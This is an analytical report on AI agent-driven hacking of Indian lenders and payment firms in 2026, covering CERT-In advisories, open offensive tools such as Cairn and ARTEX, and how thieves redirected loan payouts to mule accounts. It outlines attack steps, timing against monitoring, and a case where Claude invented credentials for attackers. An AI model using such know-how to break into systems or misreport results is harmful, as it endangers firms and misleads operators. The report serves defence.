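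Scans also can't identify a panel whose owner has hidden it well. Snorre supposes that state-backed hackers know how to do this, which might explain why he saw only groups that seemed to want money. The scans found servers in several countries, but the people renting them could be anywhere.

### The argument over open publication

The best argument for publishing these tools is that small firms, like the lender in Nagpur, could test their software more often. Skilled testers are expensive, so a small firm may pay for one test a year or none, although its software changes every few weeks. A free tool could run after every change. The models cost money, but probably not much per test. InternetUA puts the total bill at about $5,000 for the Cairn campaign that used Claude Code, in which the attacker broke into the sites of more than 100 companies. If the open tools disappeared, small lenders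 would lose the most, because large banks would carry on testing with other tools. In May, for example, South Korea's Woori Financial Group launched an AI penetration-testing platform called Xint, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

Publication also lets defenders study the tools before facing them in an attack. Joensen was able to run ARTEX himself, and found he could trick it into attacking the computer it was running on. If only criminals had had the tool, he would have had to wait until someone seized a copy or an attacker left one behind.

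The argument against ready-made tools is that they replace skill. In July the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed an open tool called T3MP3ST in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards. OECD's *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code* (2026) says the danger is that the tool can exploit weaknesses without expert supervision, but notes that nobody had yet reported any harm. Villager, an earlier Chinese tool, had raised the same worry. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* compares it in the title to Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing program that criminals have misused for years. The security company Straiker warned that people were already using Villager for attacks under the guise of testing. ITPro's headline also says "hackers" downloaded it 10,000 times, but a download count doesn't show whether the people downloading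 it were hackers or students.

Defenders and criminals don't benefit equally from the same tool. An attacker who finds a security hole can use it at once, while a lender has to repair it, which may mean waiting for a supplier or a quiet weekend. The tool also protects only the firms that run it, and a lender with no security staff probably won't run ARTEX on its own systems, though an attacker may.

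Withholding a tool like Cairn protects people only until criminals can build or find a substitute. Building one might take skilled programmers many months, but if one competent programmer with a good model can do it in a week, withholding Cairn achieves little. The basic loop is simple, and there are plenty of substitutes. Gambit Security, which investigated a criminal campaign against online marketplaces, found the attackers using Hermes and Strix as well as Cairn. Still, the attackers in all these cases used published tools instead of writing their own. Even the group Unit 42 described, which had an extra package of attack skills, started from Cairn. Publication must therefore have saved them some effort, and it presumably saves beginners more.

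So far the harm is better documented than the benefit. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups misusing Cairn for lasting access and theft. There is some evidence of honest use, because Snorre found a considerable number of apparently legitimate tests, but they were on unprotected panels where anyone could have read about the clients' weaknesses. It is harder to find accounts of small firms that used one of the four tools to find a serious flaw and then fixed it, although firms have little reason to publicize past flaws.

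A developer could try to prevent criminal use while keeping the tool useful for legitimate testing by making it refuse any target the user can't prove they control. Anyone who can program can delete such a check from open-source software, but it would still stop the least skilled criminals, at least until somebody shared a copy without it. It would also keep honest testers from accidentally testing other companies' systems.

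### The withdrawal of ARTEX

On October 7, CrowdStrike publicly tied ARTEX to the attacks on South Korean banks in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The next day the developer, whose GitHub handle was Autumn-27, announced that "given the misuse of the tool" ARTEX would become closed source, with no more updates, public versions or support. The developer opposed any illegal use and accepted no responsibility for it. Reuters then found that the GitHub page was gone, The Straits Times reported. All this happened a week before CERT-In's October 15 advisory and almost four weeks before CERT-In named ARTEX as one of Crafty Falcon's tools.

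Closing the source doesn't affect copies people already have. Alum published the count of 1,465 consoles on November 9, a month after the withdrawal, and Joensen described his experiment on November 28. On December 4, *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (Landymore, 2026) still described hackers using ARTEX against companies and governments around the world. All of this activity may have relied on copies from before October 8. Nobody seems to know how many people have obtained ARTEX since then, so it is hard to tell how much the withdrawal achieved.

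Withdrawing ARTEX probably achieved a little. A newcomer now has to find a copy and trust whoever supplies it. That is risky with any hacking tool, and especially with ARTEX, which, as Landymore notes, runs without any barrier between it and the rest of the user's computer. Old copies will start to break as the programs they depend on change, but anybody with the code can maintain it, perhaps under a new name.

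The developer also never controlled the language model, which ARTEX relies on for most of its reasoning. A copy of ARTEX from October 2026 will probably hack more effectively with a model from 2027 than it did on the day of the withdrawal. The group Unit 42 described had already benefited somewhat from changing models while using Cairn. When an attack using DeepSeek V4 Flash failed, the attackers appear to have switched to the Pro version and tried again.

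## The campaign against Indian lenders and payment firms

CERT-In's October 15 advisory covers the criminal campaign in a few sentences and does not name the campaign or the industries it hit. On October 9, CERT-In had warned lenders and payment firms about thefts through their payment systems, and on November 4 it updated that warning under the name Crafty Falcon. The October 15 campaign is likely the same as Crafty Falcon, but this is an inference, as no published source seems to equate the two.

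In both campaigns, the attackers were after money, used freely available AI tools, and returned to victims that had only partly repaired their systems. The weaknesses CERT-In listed on October 15 included old test interfaces open to the internet and unencrypted keys for payment APIs. The news agency IANS reported on November 5 that Crafty Falcon's routes into financial firms included internet-facing test environments and stolen credentials. The return visits are probably the most telling similarity, because unrelated criminals could easily have been using the same free tools at the same time.

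A little evidence suggests that the campaigns were different. CERT-In presented the November text as an update to the October 9 warning, not the October 15 advisory. In another advisory, of November 20, it listed the exploitation of payment systems and the misuse of open-source AI tools as separate threats it had written about. This may only mean that the two advisories had different subjects. But if the campaigns were different, CERT-In's October 15 statement that break-ins took a few hours would no longer be evidence about the lenders.

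### From the first warning to Crafty Falcon

On October 9 CERT-In warned that hackers were stealing credentials for banks' APIs and using them to move money out of lenders' own systems. CERT-In said only that the hackers were "possibly" using AI-assisted tools, according to VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026), a Reuters report that summarises the warning.

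On October 8 and 9, somebody made more than 700 unauthorised instant transfers from accounts that two Mumbai lenders held with ICICI Bank, one of India's largest private banks. The lenders lost about $2 million, according to a police complaint that Reuters reviewed. CERT-In published its advisory on October 9, but there is no sign that it knew of this theft when it wrote the advisory. It had presumably seen earlier thefts.

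In the last week of October CERT-In trained 300 officials from over 55 financial institutions, but reports of successful break-ins continued, some from firms that had already taken corrective measures after the earlier warnings. On November 4 CERT-In announced a "significant escalation" and rated the update critical, Mathrubhumi reported. CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) quotes it as calling the threat "active and ongoing". CERT-In also dropped the word "possibly", stating that the attackers were using publicly available AI platforms, and named four of them.

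According to Deccan Chronicle, the attackers went after cryptocurrency exchanges, fintech firms, online lenders and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs). They also targeted payment aggregators and other firms that handle payments. A payment aggregator collects customers' payments on behalf of many shops and passes the money on. Most of the targeted firms run software that pays out money all day without a person looking at each payment.

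Press reports disagree about what "Crafty Falcon" refers to. IANS uses it as the name of the campaign, Mathrubhumi treats it as a hacker group, and Deccan Chronicle's headline refers to a "cyber gang". Naming a group would mean CERT-In believed the same people carried out the attacks, a stronger claim than naming a campaign, which would mean only that the attacks resemble each other and probably belong together. Anyone can download the four tools, so attacks by unrelated people may look alike, and Crafty Falcon could be several groups.

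The Home Ministry's cyber crime centre, I4C, also issued an advisory, jointly with CERT-In. Ranjan (2026) reported it on November 4 in *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*. I4C's threat analysis unit wrote that criminals were using AI agents to break into financial firms, take money through payment interfaces and erase the evidence. It said investigators were finding unauthorised transactions of several crore in individual cases. The joint advisory suggests that by November the government saw the campaign as a crime problem as much as a technical one.

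CERT-In published further advisories in mid-November and on November 20. The November 20 advisory is numbered 0062, thirteen higher than the one from October 15. Thirteen advisories in about five weeks is roughly double CERT-In's earlier 2026 average of a little over one a week, though some may not have been about AI or payments.

### How the thieves took the money

Suppose a small lender in Jaipur makes loans through a phone app. In a normal transaction, a customer applies for ₹40,000, and the lender's software checks and approves the application. The lender keeps its money in an account at an ordinary bank, so its software sends the bank an instruction through a payment API. The instruction includes the amount, the customer's account number, and a credential showing that it comes from the lender. The bank pays, often within seconds.

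The bank checks that a loan instruction is genuine but does not know whether the customer exists, so anyone who can send an instruction in the lender's name can empty the lender's account. Something like this happened in Mumbai, where hackers compromised the API link that carried loan instructions to ICICI Bank, according to the police complaint.

The attackers first need a way into the lender's systems. I4C and CERT-In list unpatched software and badly configured internet-facing servers as entry points. Ranjan adds that customer websites and complaint-handling interfaces are becoming entry points too. A complaints page has to accept messages from strangers, so a company can't close it to outsiders. CERT-In's November update also mentions cloud infrastructure and modified copies of mobile apps, which can send requests the real apps would not.

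Once inside, the attackers look for the disbursement system, the software that releases approved loans. The most detailed public account of this stage is a report in the Hindi daily Dainik Jagran (2026) on the Delhi Police investigation. For seven or eight days, malware in the lenders' systems collected details of loans that had been approved but not yet paid. The thieves then sent a false command to release the loans, with a mule account's number in place of the borrower's.

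Loan payouts are a clever target because the lender expects the money to leave its account. The loan is real and approved, and only the destination of the payment is wrong. Staff who review the day's payments may see nothing odd, and the first person to notice could be the borrower, when the money doesn't arrive.

The false command also had to get past the lender's firewall. Many lenders run their websites on rented cloud servers, and their firewalls accept traffic from the cloud company's addresses. But anyone can rent servers from the same company, and the police found that the thieves had done so. IANS describes attackers sending traffic through trusted third-party services to get around security controls, which is probably the same method or a similar one. The same report says the attackers first made very small payments to test whether a compromised system would carry out their commands.

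The money then goes to mule accounts. Some holders knowingly rent out their accounts, and others may not understand what they have agreed to. The criminals then quickly move or withdraw the money through two payment systems, as Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) also reported. The Immediate Payment Service (IMPS) moves money between Indian banks immediately. National Electronic Funds Transfer (NEFT) processes transfers in half-hourly batches, which is slower but still fast compared with a police investigation. Both systems run 24 hours a day, all year.

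Somebody stole money from Niyogin Fintech by making 21 unauthorised transfers through the company's portal at AU Small Finance Bank to accounts at nine banks, according to Apraj in *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm's Network*. Each bank received two or three transfers on average, which probably looked unremarkable. Anyone trying to stop the money would have had to contact all nine banks.

Finally, the attackers delete transaction records and hide their traces, which makes it harder to find out how they got in and to recover the money. But an intruder can delete records only on systems it controls, and the lender's bank and the banks that received the money have their own records of the transfers. Niyogin discovered its loss in a reconciliation audit, which compares two sets of records. A lender that checks its records against its bank's every hour could catch such a theft early, even if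 the intruder has wiped the lender's own records, while one that checks monthly will learn about it when the money is long gone.

### Weekends, holidays and small lenders

CERT-In found that attackers increasingly struck on weekends and holidays, when fewer people were watching. Payment systems run on Sundays, but many of the people who could stop a theft are at home. Someone at the lender has to notice the theft and call the bank, which has to block further payments, and the banks holding the mule accounts have to freeze the money that has already arrived. If any of these people can't be reached until Monday, the thieves have the rest of the weekend to withdraw it. CERT-In published its update four days before Diwali, when much of India takes time off.

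The best-documented theft doesn't fit this pattern, since it took place on October 8 and 9, a Thursday and a Friday. CERT-In wrote that attackers had "increasingly" chosen quiet periods, so they may have changed their habits after October 9, or the Mumbai thieves may not have needed a quiet period. It is hard to tell which without dates for more of the thefts.

Small lenders seem to have been exposed partly because of poor security. A person familiar with regulators' thinking told Reuters that hackers regard smaller lenders, non-bank lenders and their outside suppliers as "softer targets". Dainik Jagran reported that many small finance companies have flaws in the code of their apps or websites. Mathrubhumi, in an October article on the same wave of thefts, also pointed to weak security at small firms.

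Many small companies have weak security, but small lenders are more attractive targets because they hold money waiting to go out as loans and have software with authority to send it. A furniture shop with the same flaws would lose its customer list and perhaps some card details, which a thief would have to sell. A small lender also makes many modest payments to people it has never paid before, so payments to unknown accounts look normal. A bank might well stop the payments if a steel manufacturer suddenly paid 700 strangers, but a lender does this every week.

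The suppliers matter because small lenders often buy their loan software instead of writing it, and a flaw in a shared product exposes every lender that uses it. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, also sees the connections between firms as a weak point. VCCircle reports that in a series of meetings in October, the RBI asked banks to look for weaknesses in the APIs they use to deal with non-bank lenders and fintechs.

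IANS also names three financial firms that suffered cyberattacks in October: State Bank of India, AU Small Finance Bank and the microfinance lender Spandana Sphoorty. The incident at State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, was a leak of data on 3,900 customers, and in late October the bank had not yet identified the weakness responsible. A data leak differs from a theft through a payment API, and its inclusion in a report about Crafty Falcon doesn't show that Crafty Falcon did it. AU itself may not have been breached. Niyogin's money left through its AU portal, but thieves who had taken over Niyogin's access could have moved it without breaking into the bank.

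### What the lenders lost

CERT-In gave no total for the losses. The figures in the press come mostly from police sources and police complaints, and they cover different groups of victims.

The largest figure is more than ₹300 crore (₹3 billion, or roughly $30 million). Dainik Jagran attributed it on November 17 to Delhi Police sources, who said NBFCs across India had filed more than 150 complaints over three months. The Malayalam-language outlet Madhyamam (2026) had reported the same amount and period the day before.

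Mathrubhumi had already put the losses at more than ₹300 crore in its October 29 headline. If the three months ended in mid-November, the lenders had lost most of that money in the first two and a half months. Given CERT-In's talk of escalation, it seems less likely that the thefts slowed in November than that the November reports repeated a figure from a few weeks earlier. If they did, the true total by mid-November was higher.

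The second figure, more than ₹65 crore, is the amount that 12 finance companies in and around Delhi lost in the same three months. The first figure already includes these losses, so adding the two to get ₹365 crore would count them twice. The police sources described the 12 cases as part of something larger and then gave the national numbers for the same period.

| Victims | Reported loss | Basis | Connection to AI |
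|---|---|---|---|
| NBFCs across India, more than 150 complaints | More than ₹300 crore in three months | Delhi Police sources | Not established for each complaint |
| 12 finance companies in and around Delhi (included in the row above) | More than ₹65 crore in the same three months | Delhi Police cases | AI hacking tools used, but the number of cases is not given |
| Two Mumbai lenders with accounts at ICICI Bank | About $2 million on October 8 and 9 | Police complaint | None reported |
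| Niyogin Fintech | ₹5.23 crore in 21 transfers | Police case | None reported |

The Delhi firms lost an average of about ₹5.4 crore each, while the national figures work out at about ₹2 crore per complaint. The gap may arise because the Delhi figure is based on first information reports, the documents with which Indian police formally open a case, while the national figure is based on complaints, which probably include smaller thefts and may include several from one company. Both averages are close to I4C's description of transactions of several crore in individual cases.

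The totals also come from unnamed police sources and are based on losses that companies claimed in their complaints, before anyone had checked them. They leave out firms that kept quiet to protect their reputation and firms that haven't yet noticed a loss. The count covers only NBFCs, so it can't show whether they suffered more than banks or payment aggregators, although CERT-In had received reports from banks as well.

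The evidence that attackers used AI is stronger for the campaign as a whole than for any particular theft. CERT-In and I4C both state that attackers used AI agents against financial firms. Dainik Jagran reports that the thieves in the Delhi cases also used AI hacking tools, but it doesn't say in how many of the 12 cases or for which steps. The police sources don't say that AI tools were involved in the ₹300 crore as a whole. No published account of an individual theft shows which steps an AI agent carried out.

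The method is little help in telling whether the thieves used AI agents, because a person could do all of it. The 700 transfers in Mumbai work out at about one every four minutes if the thieves spread them evenly over the two days. Typing them in by hand would be tedious, but an ordinary script could send them, and programmers have written scripts like that for decades. In Delhi, the malware waited in the lenders' systems for seven or eight days, much longer than the few hours from first access to final impact that CERT-In described on October 15. The police may be describing a different set of thefts, or the malware may have needed to wait until enough approved loans had accumulated. Either way, the ₹300 crore is better described as the reported loss from a wave of hacking against small lenders, in which some attackers used AI agents, than as the amount that AI stole.

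### Arrests and frozen money

By November 17 the Delhi Police's cyber unit had arrested 20 people in the 12 cases around the capital. All were accused of creating or supplying mule accounts, but none was accused of the break-ins.

That is how such investigations usually go, because a mule account is tied to a name, a phone number and a bank branch, while the hacker may have left only the address of a rented server. The arrests could still lead further if some of the 20 know who hired them. They also matter because, even when an AI agent can break into a lender, the thieves still need accounts to receive the money, and opening bank accounts in India still takes people with identity documents. A shortage of mule accounts would limit the thefts even if the hacking tools improved.

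By mid-November, the police had also traced and frozen ₹18 crore of the ₹65 crore before the thieves could withdraw it as cash or turn it into cryptocurrency. The 12 firms may not recover all of it, and lenders normally have to wait for a legal process to release frozen money. One of the cases, which came to light in October, concerned a company that had lost ₹3 crore.

### Who was behind the thefts

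Mathrubhumi blamed "Chinese hackers" in its October 29 headline, six days before CERT-In named the four tools, so the claim can't rest on CERT-In's list. It may partly reflect news from South Korea, where CrowdStrike had linked a Chinese tool to attacks on banks three weeks earlier. A week later, CNA's more careful headline linked the tools to China without mentioning the people using them.

CERT-In did not allege state coordination, and the tools' origin doesn't show who used them, though the attackers could still be Chinese. Records of the payments for their servers, or of the accounts where the cryptocurrency ended up, would be better evidence of who they were, but no such records are public for the Indian thefts.

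Dainik Jagran, however, reports that the criminals who used to cheat ordinary people by phone now go after finance companies too. Until recently they specialised in the "digital arrest", in which a caller poses as a police officer and frightens the victim into paying. If the report is right, people who were running phone scams in the spring were breaking into lenders' servers by the autumn. That would be a striking example of what CERT-In warned about in April, that AI could let people with less skill carry out attacks.

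The evidence for this is thin, however. The newspaper may only mean that fraud in general has moved from individuals to companies. The mule accounts could also give a false impression of continuity, because phone fraudsters and hackers both need them and may buy them from the same suppliers. In that case the police would keep finding the same people behind the accounts even if the people directing the crimes were new.

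The police sources also described the Delhi cases as the work of a large syndicate operating across the country. "Syndicate" implies shared management and profits, but the published details show only a shared method. More than 150 complaints in three months is a lot for one group, but possible with automated tools, given that a single group had loaded over 1,100 attack projects into its Cairn panels. It is equally plausible that five or six groups copied one another after the first thefts succeeded.

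### Beyond the financial sector

On November 20 CERT-In published another critical advisory, CIAD-2026-0062. It covers two kinds of incident, which CERT-In described separately.

The first is payment fraud outside finance. CERT-In had received reports of unauthorised transactions at technology companies that support government-linked payments, and at platforms that pay vendors and business partners. In these cases the attackers often changed the business records that determine who gets paid, or the settings that determine who must approve a payment, and then let the normal process run without tampering with the payment API.

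A technology company might handle a state government's payments to suppliers, including a firm that repairs school roofs. An intruder could replace the firm's bank account number in the supplier list with that of a mule account and do nothing else. When the firm sends a genuine invoice two weeks later, an official would approve it and the system would pay the thief. The payment would pass every check because it matches the supplier list, which the intruder has altered. CERT-In therefore advises verifying the records and the authority for a payment as well as the payment request.

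In the earlier Delhi thefts, the thieves also picked real payments that somebody had approved and changed where the money went. But they still had to send the lender's system a false command, whereas in the newer cases an unsuspecting employee may set off the payment.

IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026), a news agency report of November 21, says that criminals are increasingly using AI-powered tools to manipulate these payment processes. This goes beyond the advisory, in which CERT-In described the payment frauds without mentioning AI or Crafty Falcon and presented its findings about AI tools as the result of "separate threat-hunting activities". The IANS report also says the criminals target programming languages such as Java and PHP, presumably meaning software written in those languages.

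It isn't clear that the campaign against lenders spread to these companies. The same thieves may have moved on as lenders improved their defences, or other criminals may have read about the thefts and looked for similar targets. It is also possible that the frauds were happening all along and that companies outside finance started reporting them after a month of warnings. Criminals have long swapped suppliers' bank details, often using only a convincing email.

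The second kind of incident does involve AI. CERT-In's threat hunting found agentic attack tools in use against businesses, service providers, government organisations, universities and research institutions. The agents scouted for exposed systems, attacked credentials and gained unauthorised access to systems and data. They also quickly prepared attacks on known flaws, partly by studying the updates that software makers publish to fix them. CERT-In described the October campaign as financially motivated but did not say the same of this activity, and universities are unlikely targets for payment theft. Some of these attackers may have wanted research data or access they could use later.

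## What the AI agents changed and what they did not

No public account of an individual Indian theft shows which steps an AI agent carried out. The case that agents made a difference therefore rests mostly on one paragraph of CERT-In's October 15 advisory, headed "Weaknesses exploited at machine speed", which describes the criminal campaign as a whole. CERT-In wrote that attackers got from first access to final impact in a few hours, where this had taken days, and that several agents worked in parallel for hours to days. It added that if victims had repaired their systems incompletely, attackers hit them again within days and at greater scale.

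"Machine speed" is a slightly odd name for something that takes a few hours, though CERT-In used it again in November, as CNA reported. A program that only copies files or tries passwords can finish in seconds, so a few hours suggests a mixture of quick steps and slower ones, such as a model reading pages of output or a person deciding whether to go on.

### From days to a few hours

CERT-In wrote that agentic tools "compressed" the time, which is a claim about cause as well as timing. It did not say how many intrusions it had timed, how it did so, or where the figure of "days" came from. The Straits Times wrote of attacks that "once took days", which sounds like a comparison with earlier attacks in general. CERT-In's sentence could also mean that these attackers had been slower before they got the tools. That would be much better evidence that the tools made the difference, because the attackers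 and targets would be roughly the same and only the tools would have changed.

Human attackers had already sped up without agentic attack tools, so a comparison with earlier attacks in general would be weak. In *2023 State of the Threat*, the security company Secureworks reported that the typical ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, took just under 24 hours from getting in to locking the files. A year earlier it had taken four and a half days. In a tenth of cases it took less than five hours. Secureworks thought the gangs were mainly trying to finish before anyone noticed them.

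The measurement also depends on how investigators date first access and final impact. For a lender, final impact is presumably the moment the money leaves. First access is harder to date. If the intruders have deleted their earliest traces, an investigator will date it too late and the intrusion will look faster than it was. The same happens if one criminal gets in, waits a week and sells the password to another. The Delhi Police described malware that sat in lenders' systems for seven or eight days, so the choice of starting point could change the measured time from hours to days.

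Even so, the claim is probably right in direction. A human intruder spends much of a three-day break-in reading results, looking things up and sleeping. An agent can read and look things up quickly, and it doesn't need sleep. But break-ins that use these tools aren't always fast. The Cairn operations that Unit 42 studied lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

### What a four-hour break-in does to a firm's defences

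Suppose a lender in Indore has one employee who reviews its security alerts every twelve hours. (The numbers in this example are invented.) An intruder who needs three days is in the system during six reviews, while one who needs four hours is there for one at most. If four-hour break-ins start at random times, two out of three will begin and end between reviews.

In this example, the employee has a 30% chance of recognising the intrusion at each review, and locking the intruder out then takes two hours. A review therefore helps only if it comes at least two hours before the intruder finishes. The three-day intruder leaves 70 useful hours, with five or six reviews in them, and the chance that they all fail is about 13%. The four-hour intruder leaves two useful hours, with a one-in-six chance that a review falls in them and a 30% chance that it reveals the intrusion. With the same employee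 doing the same work, the lender stops the slow intruder about 87% of the time and the fast one about 5% of the time.

Hourly reviews would bring the second figure back up to about 51% if each review were still as good. But a small lender couldn't staff 24 reviews a day and would have to leave them largely to software.

If the employee doesn't work weekends, nobody looks at the alerts for the 60 hours between eight on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning. A thief who needs two days can start on Friday night and finish unseen, without any AI. CERT-In's November finding that attackers increasingly struck on weekends and holidays is a little puzzling, because somebody who can finish in four hours has less need of a long weekend. Perhaps not all the break-ins were that fast, or perhaps the thieves were less worried about the lender's alerts than about the banks freezing the money afterwards.

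The example also assumes that there is an alert to review. Aryan cites experts who say companies still lack a full picture of what happens on their networks, even with the latest security products. If the intruder has a valid key and sets off no alert, each review has a 0% chance of success, so having three days instead of four hours doesn't help the defenders. This was apparently the case at the organisations the test agents entered, so a slower agent would probably have made no difference.

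### Several agents at once

In its second observation, CERT-In said only that the parallel work was consistent with the tools' documentation, and it did not explain how it had observed the agents. The best evidence would be records from the attackers' servers, like those Unit 42 used for its account of Cairn. Evidence from the victim's side is harder to interpret, because five agents can look much like one ordinary scanning program that sends five requests at a time. Such programs have existed for decades. CERT-In also did not say how many agents there were or compare the attack with one by a single agent.

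The operation probably starts well before anyone gets in, which would explain why the agents worked for "hours to days" even though the attackers needed only a few hours to get from first access to final impact.

If a lender has 20 systems that face the internet and an agent needs an hour to examine each one, one agent needs 20 hours and five agents need four. Extra agents help much less with the later steps, because those steps depend on each other. For example, an agent can't use a payment key before finding it. If the later steps take three hours, five agents cut the whole job from 23 hours to seven, but the time from first access to final impact is still three hours.

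If real attacks resemble this, parallel agents explain how attackers could search so many systems, but not much of the drop from days to hours. Most of that drop would have to come from something else, such as the model choosing the next step faster than a person would, or the attackers finding a payment key early.

Running agents in parallel should also make an attack easier to spot, provided that a person or a system is monitoring, because five agents leave about as many traces in four hours as one agent leaves in 20. The attacker can avoid this by sending each agent to a different lender. Each lender then sees the activity of only one agent, while the banks and the police may have to deal with five thefts on the same Saturday.

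### Second attacks

Kanchwala warned that firms that leave gaps open could be attacked again, while CERT-In reported that such repeat attacks had already happened. CERT-In did not say how many victims the attackers hit twice, what those victims had failed to repair, or whether the same people carried out both attacks.

It also did not say what happened to victims that made thorough repairs, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much the repairs mattered. Hindsight is also a problem, because when intruders break into a company a second time, investigators will nearly always find something the company hadn't fixed and conclude that the repair was incomplete. In some cases "attacked again" may be the wrong description, because the intruders had kept a hidden way in and never left.

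Still, agents would plausibly make second attacks easier, because a tool like Cairn keeps a written record of what it has found. On the second visit the agents can skip most of the search and retry whatever failed the first time, perhaps with a newer model, for the price of running that model for an afternoon. Human criminals also return to old victims, but each return takes evenings they could have spent on somebody else.

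A lender in Kochi might discover that thieves got in with a stolen password, change the password, and go back to work without knowing that the thieves also copied a payment key from an old test server. The key still works, so a second theft can start roughly where the first ended, and it wouldn't be surprising if it were larger. None of this requires an AI agent, and of CERT-In's three observations, this one is the weakest evidence that AI changed anything.

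### The weaknesses were old

CERT-In then wrote that the root weaknesses in all the recent incidents were "conventional". Its list includes the five in this table. The second and third columns are background and inference and do not come from the advisory.

| Weakness | How it commonly arises | What an agent probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials left in program code | A programmer shares a project and forgets that a key is in it | Patience to read every file, including old versions |
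| Old test interfaces still open to the internet | A team finishes testing and never switches the test site off | The ability to check every address a company uses |
| Unpatched software | A repair exists, but installing it would interrupt business | A shorter wait between the repair's publication and the first attacks |
| Logins without a second check | Staff dislike the extra step, or the software is too old for it | Not much, since anyone with the password can get in |
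| Unencrypted keys for payment APIs | Software stores the key as plain text so that it can start by itself | Quick recognition of what the key is for |

None of these would have surprised a security tester in 2016.

According to CERT-In, the weaknesses were old but the threat was new because AI had found and exploited them "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers". The quotation appears in Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), which took it from The Hindu. CERT-In published no figures for this comparison.

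"More exhaustively" may be the most important part. An agent can read all of a company's public code, whereas a person looks in the likely places and gets bored. Many small firms have been safe mainly because nobody bothered to look, and they lose that protection when searching takes little effort.

Suppose a lender has left a payment key in a public file, and each month there is a 1% chance that a criminal finds it. Over a year the risk is about 11%, and a busy manager might put the problem off. If agents raise the monthly chance to 20%, the risk over a year is about 93%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how agents can leave the weakness and its repair unchanged while giving the lender less time to make the repair.

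The "conventional" methods in the Indian incidents mainly show what the agents needed, not the limit of what they can do, because an intruder with a choice takes the easy way in. Bot Mutiny notes that the news site TechCrunch contrasted the Indian disclosures with the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents found and used software flaws to run code on the company's servers. Kanchwala adds that those agents were in an internal hacking evaluation with reduced safeguards and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. In other tests, agents got in more easily: Claude entered three companies' systems partly through weak passwords, and Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three more.

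### Cases in other countries

If CERT-In's account is right, similar attacks elsewhere should look similar, and in some cases other investigators have published more detail.

Two of the cases involve ARTEX. The attacks on South Korean banks began in late September, according to InternetUA. A group with links to China also used ARTEX for espionage against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. This supports CERT-In's point about reach, since spying on that scale would once have needed a large staff. However, the organisations targeted were not necessarily breached. Automated tools let attackers make many attempts with little effort, so the number of targets is a weaker sign of success than it used to be.

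The Cairn campaign that cost about $5,000 is better evidence on this point, because its victim count includes only companies whose websites the attacker broke into. InternetUA places the more than 100 victims in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The cost was less than $50 per company, though that probably excludes the time the attacker spent setting up Cairn, connecting it to the models and deciding what to do with the results. But even if that took a month of skilled work, the cost per company would be low enough to make very small firms worth attacking.

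This case fits CERT-In's point about old weaknesses less well. The attacker used Cairn to search automatically for hidden vulnerabilities, which seems to involve more than exploiting obvious security lapses. How much more depends on whether the flaws were new to everyone or only to the affected companies.

Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that broke into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attacker had limited technical skill and used commercial AI services. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited flaws in the firewalls. The attacker got in through management pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. When a network was well defended, the attacker usually moved on to an easier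 one.

Team Cymru later made the connection with CyberStrikeAI when it found the tool running on a server that the attacker had used. This shows that the attacker had the tool, but not that the tool opened 600 firewalls. An ordinary script might have been enough to get past weak passwords.

In the best-known earlier case, Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few. It relied mostly on common open-source hacking programs, which Claude chose and ran.

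Claude also made things up. It sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. This checking is one reason an attack with a fast agent may still last for hours. The case is a year old and the models of late 2026 are much more capable, so it is more useful as history than as a guide to how often agents fail today.

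### Tests without defenders

Investigators of real attacks have to reconstruct what the agent did from the traces that remain, whereas testers know exactly what the agent started with and how much help it had. Britain's AI Security Institute published test results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is an imitation company network built for practice attacks.

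Both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had hardened this network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had first seen a model beat its small, weakly defended network only in April.

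The models had some advantages. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than it had intended. Most importantly for a comparison with India, the network had no active defenders to review alerts, cancel keys or phone the bank. In the Indore example above, this would be like setting the chance of recognising an intrusion to zero. The test shows that the models can find their way through a hardened network, but not whether they could do so before a competent security team removed them.

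For a small lender at nine o'clock on a Saturday evening, of course, having no active defenders is fairly realistic.

We can't assume that the thieves in India had this level of ability, because CERT-In hasn't said which models they used. Attackers elsewhere have often used Chinese open-weight models, which are some months behind the best American ones. But that lag is short, and this result makes it risky to assume that agents will keep needing old weaknesses. Repairing those weaknesses removes the easiest routes, which matters a lot against an attacker who gives up easily but may only delay a model that can do its own research.

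### How much of the work was the machine's?

Even someone who accepts every incident in this section could object to the phrase "AI-driven", or to CERT-In's "AI agent driven incidents", because people picked the targets, rented the servers, arranged the mule accounts and kept the money. In one of the Cairn operations, someone had also supplied the passwords. If getting those was the hard part, the agents did only the easier work, though they did it quickly.

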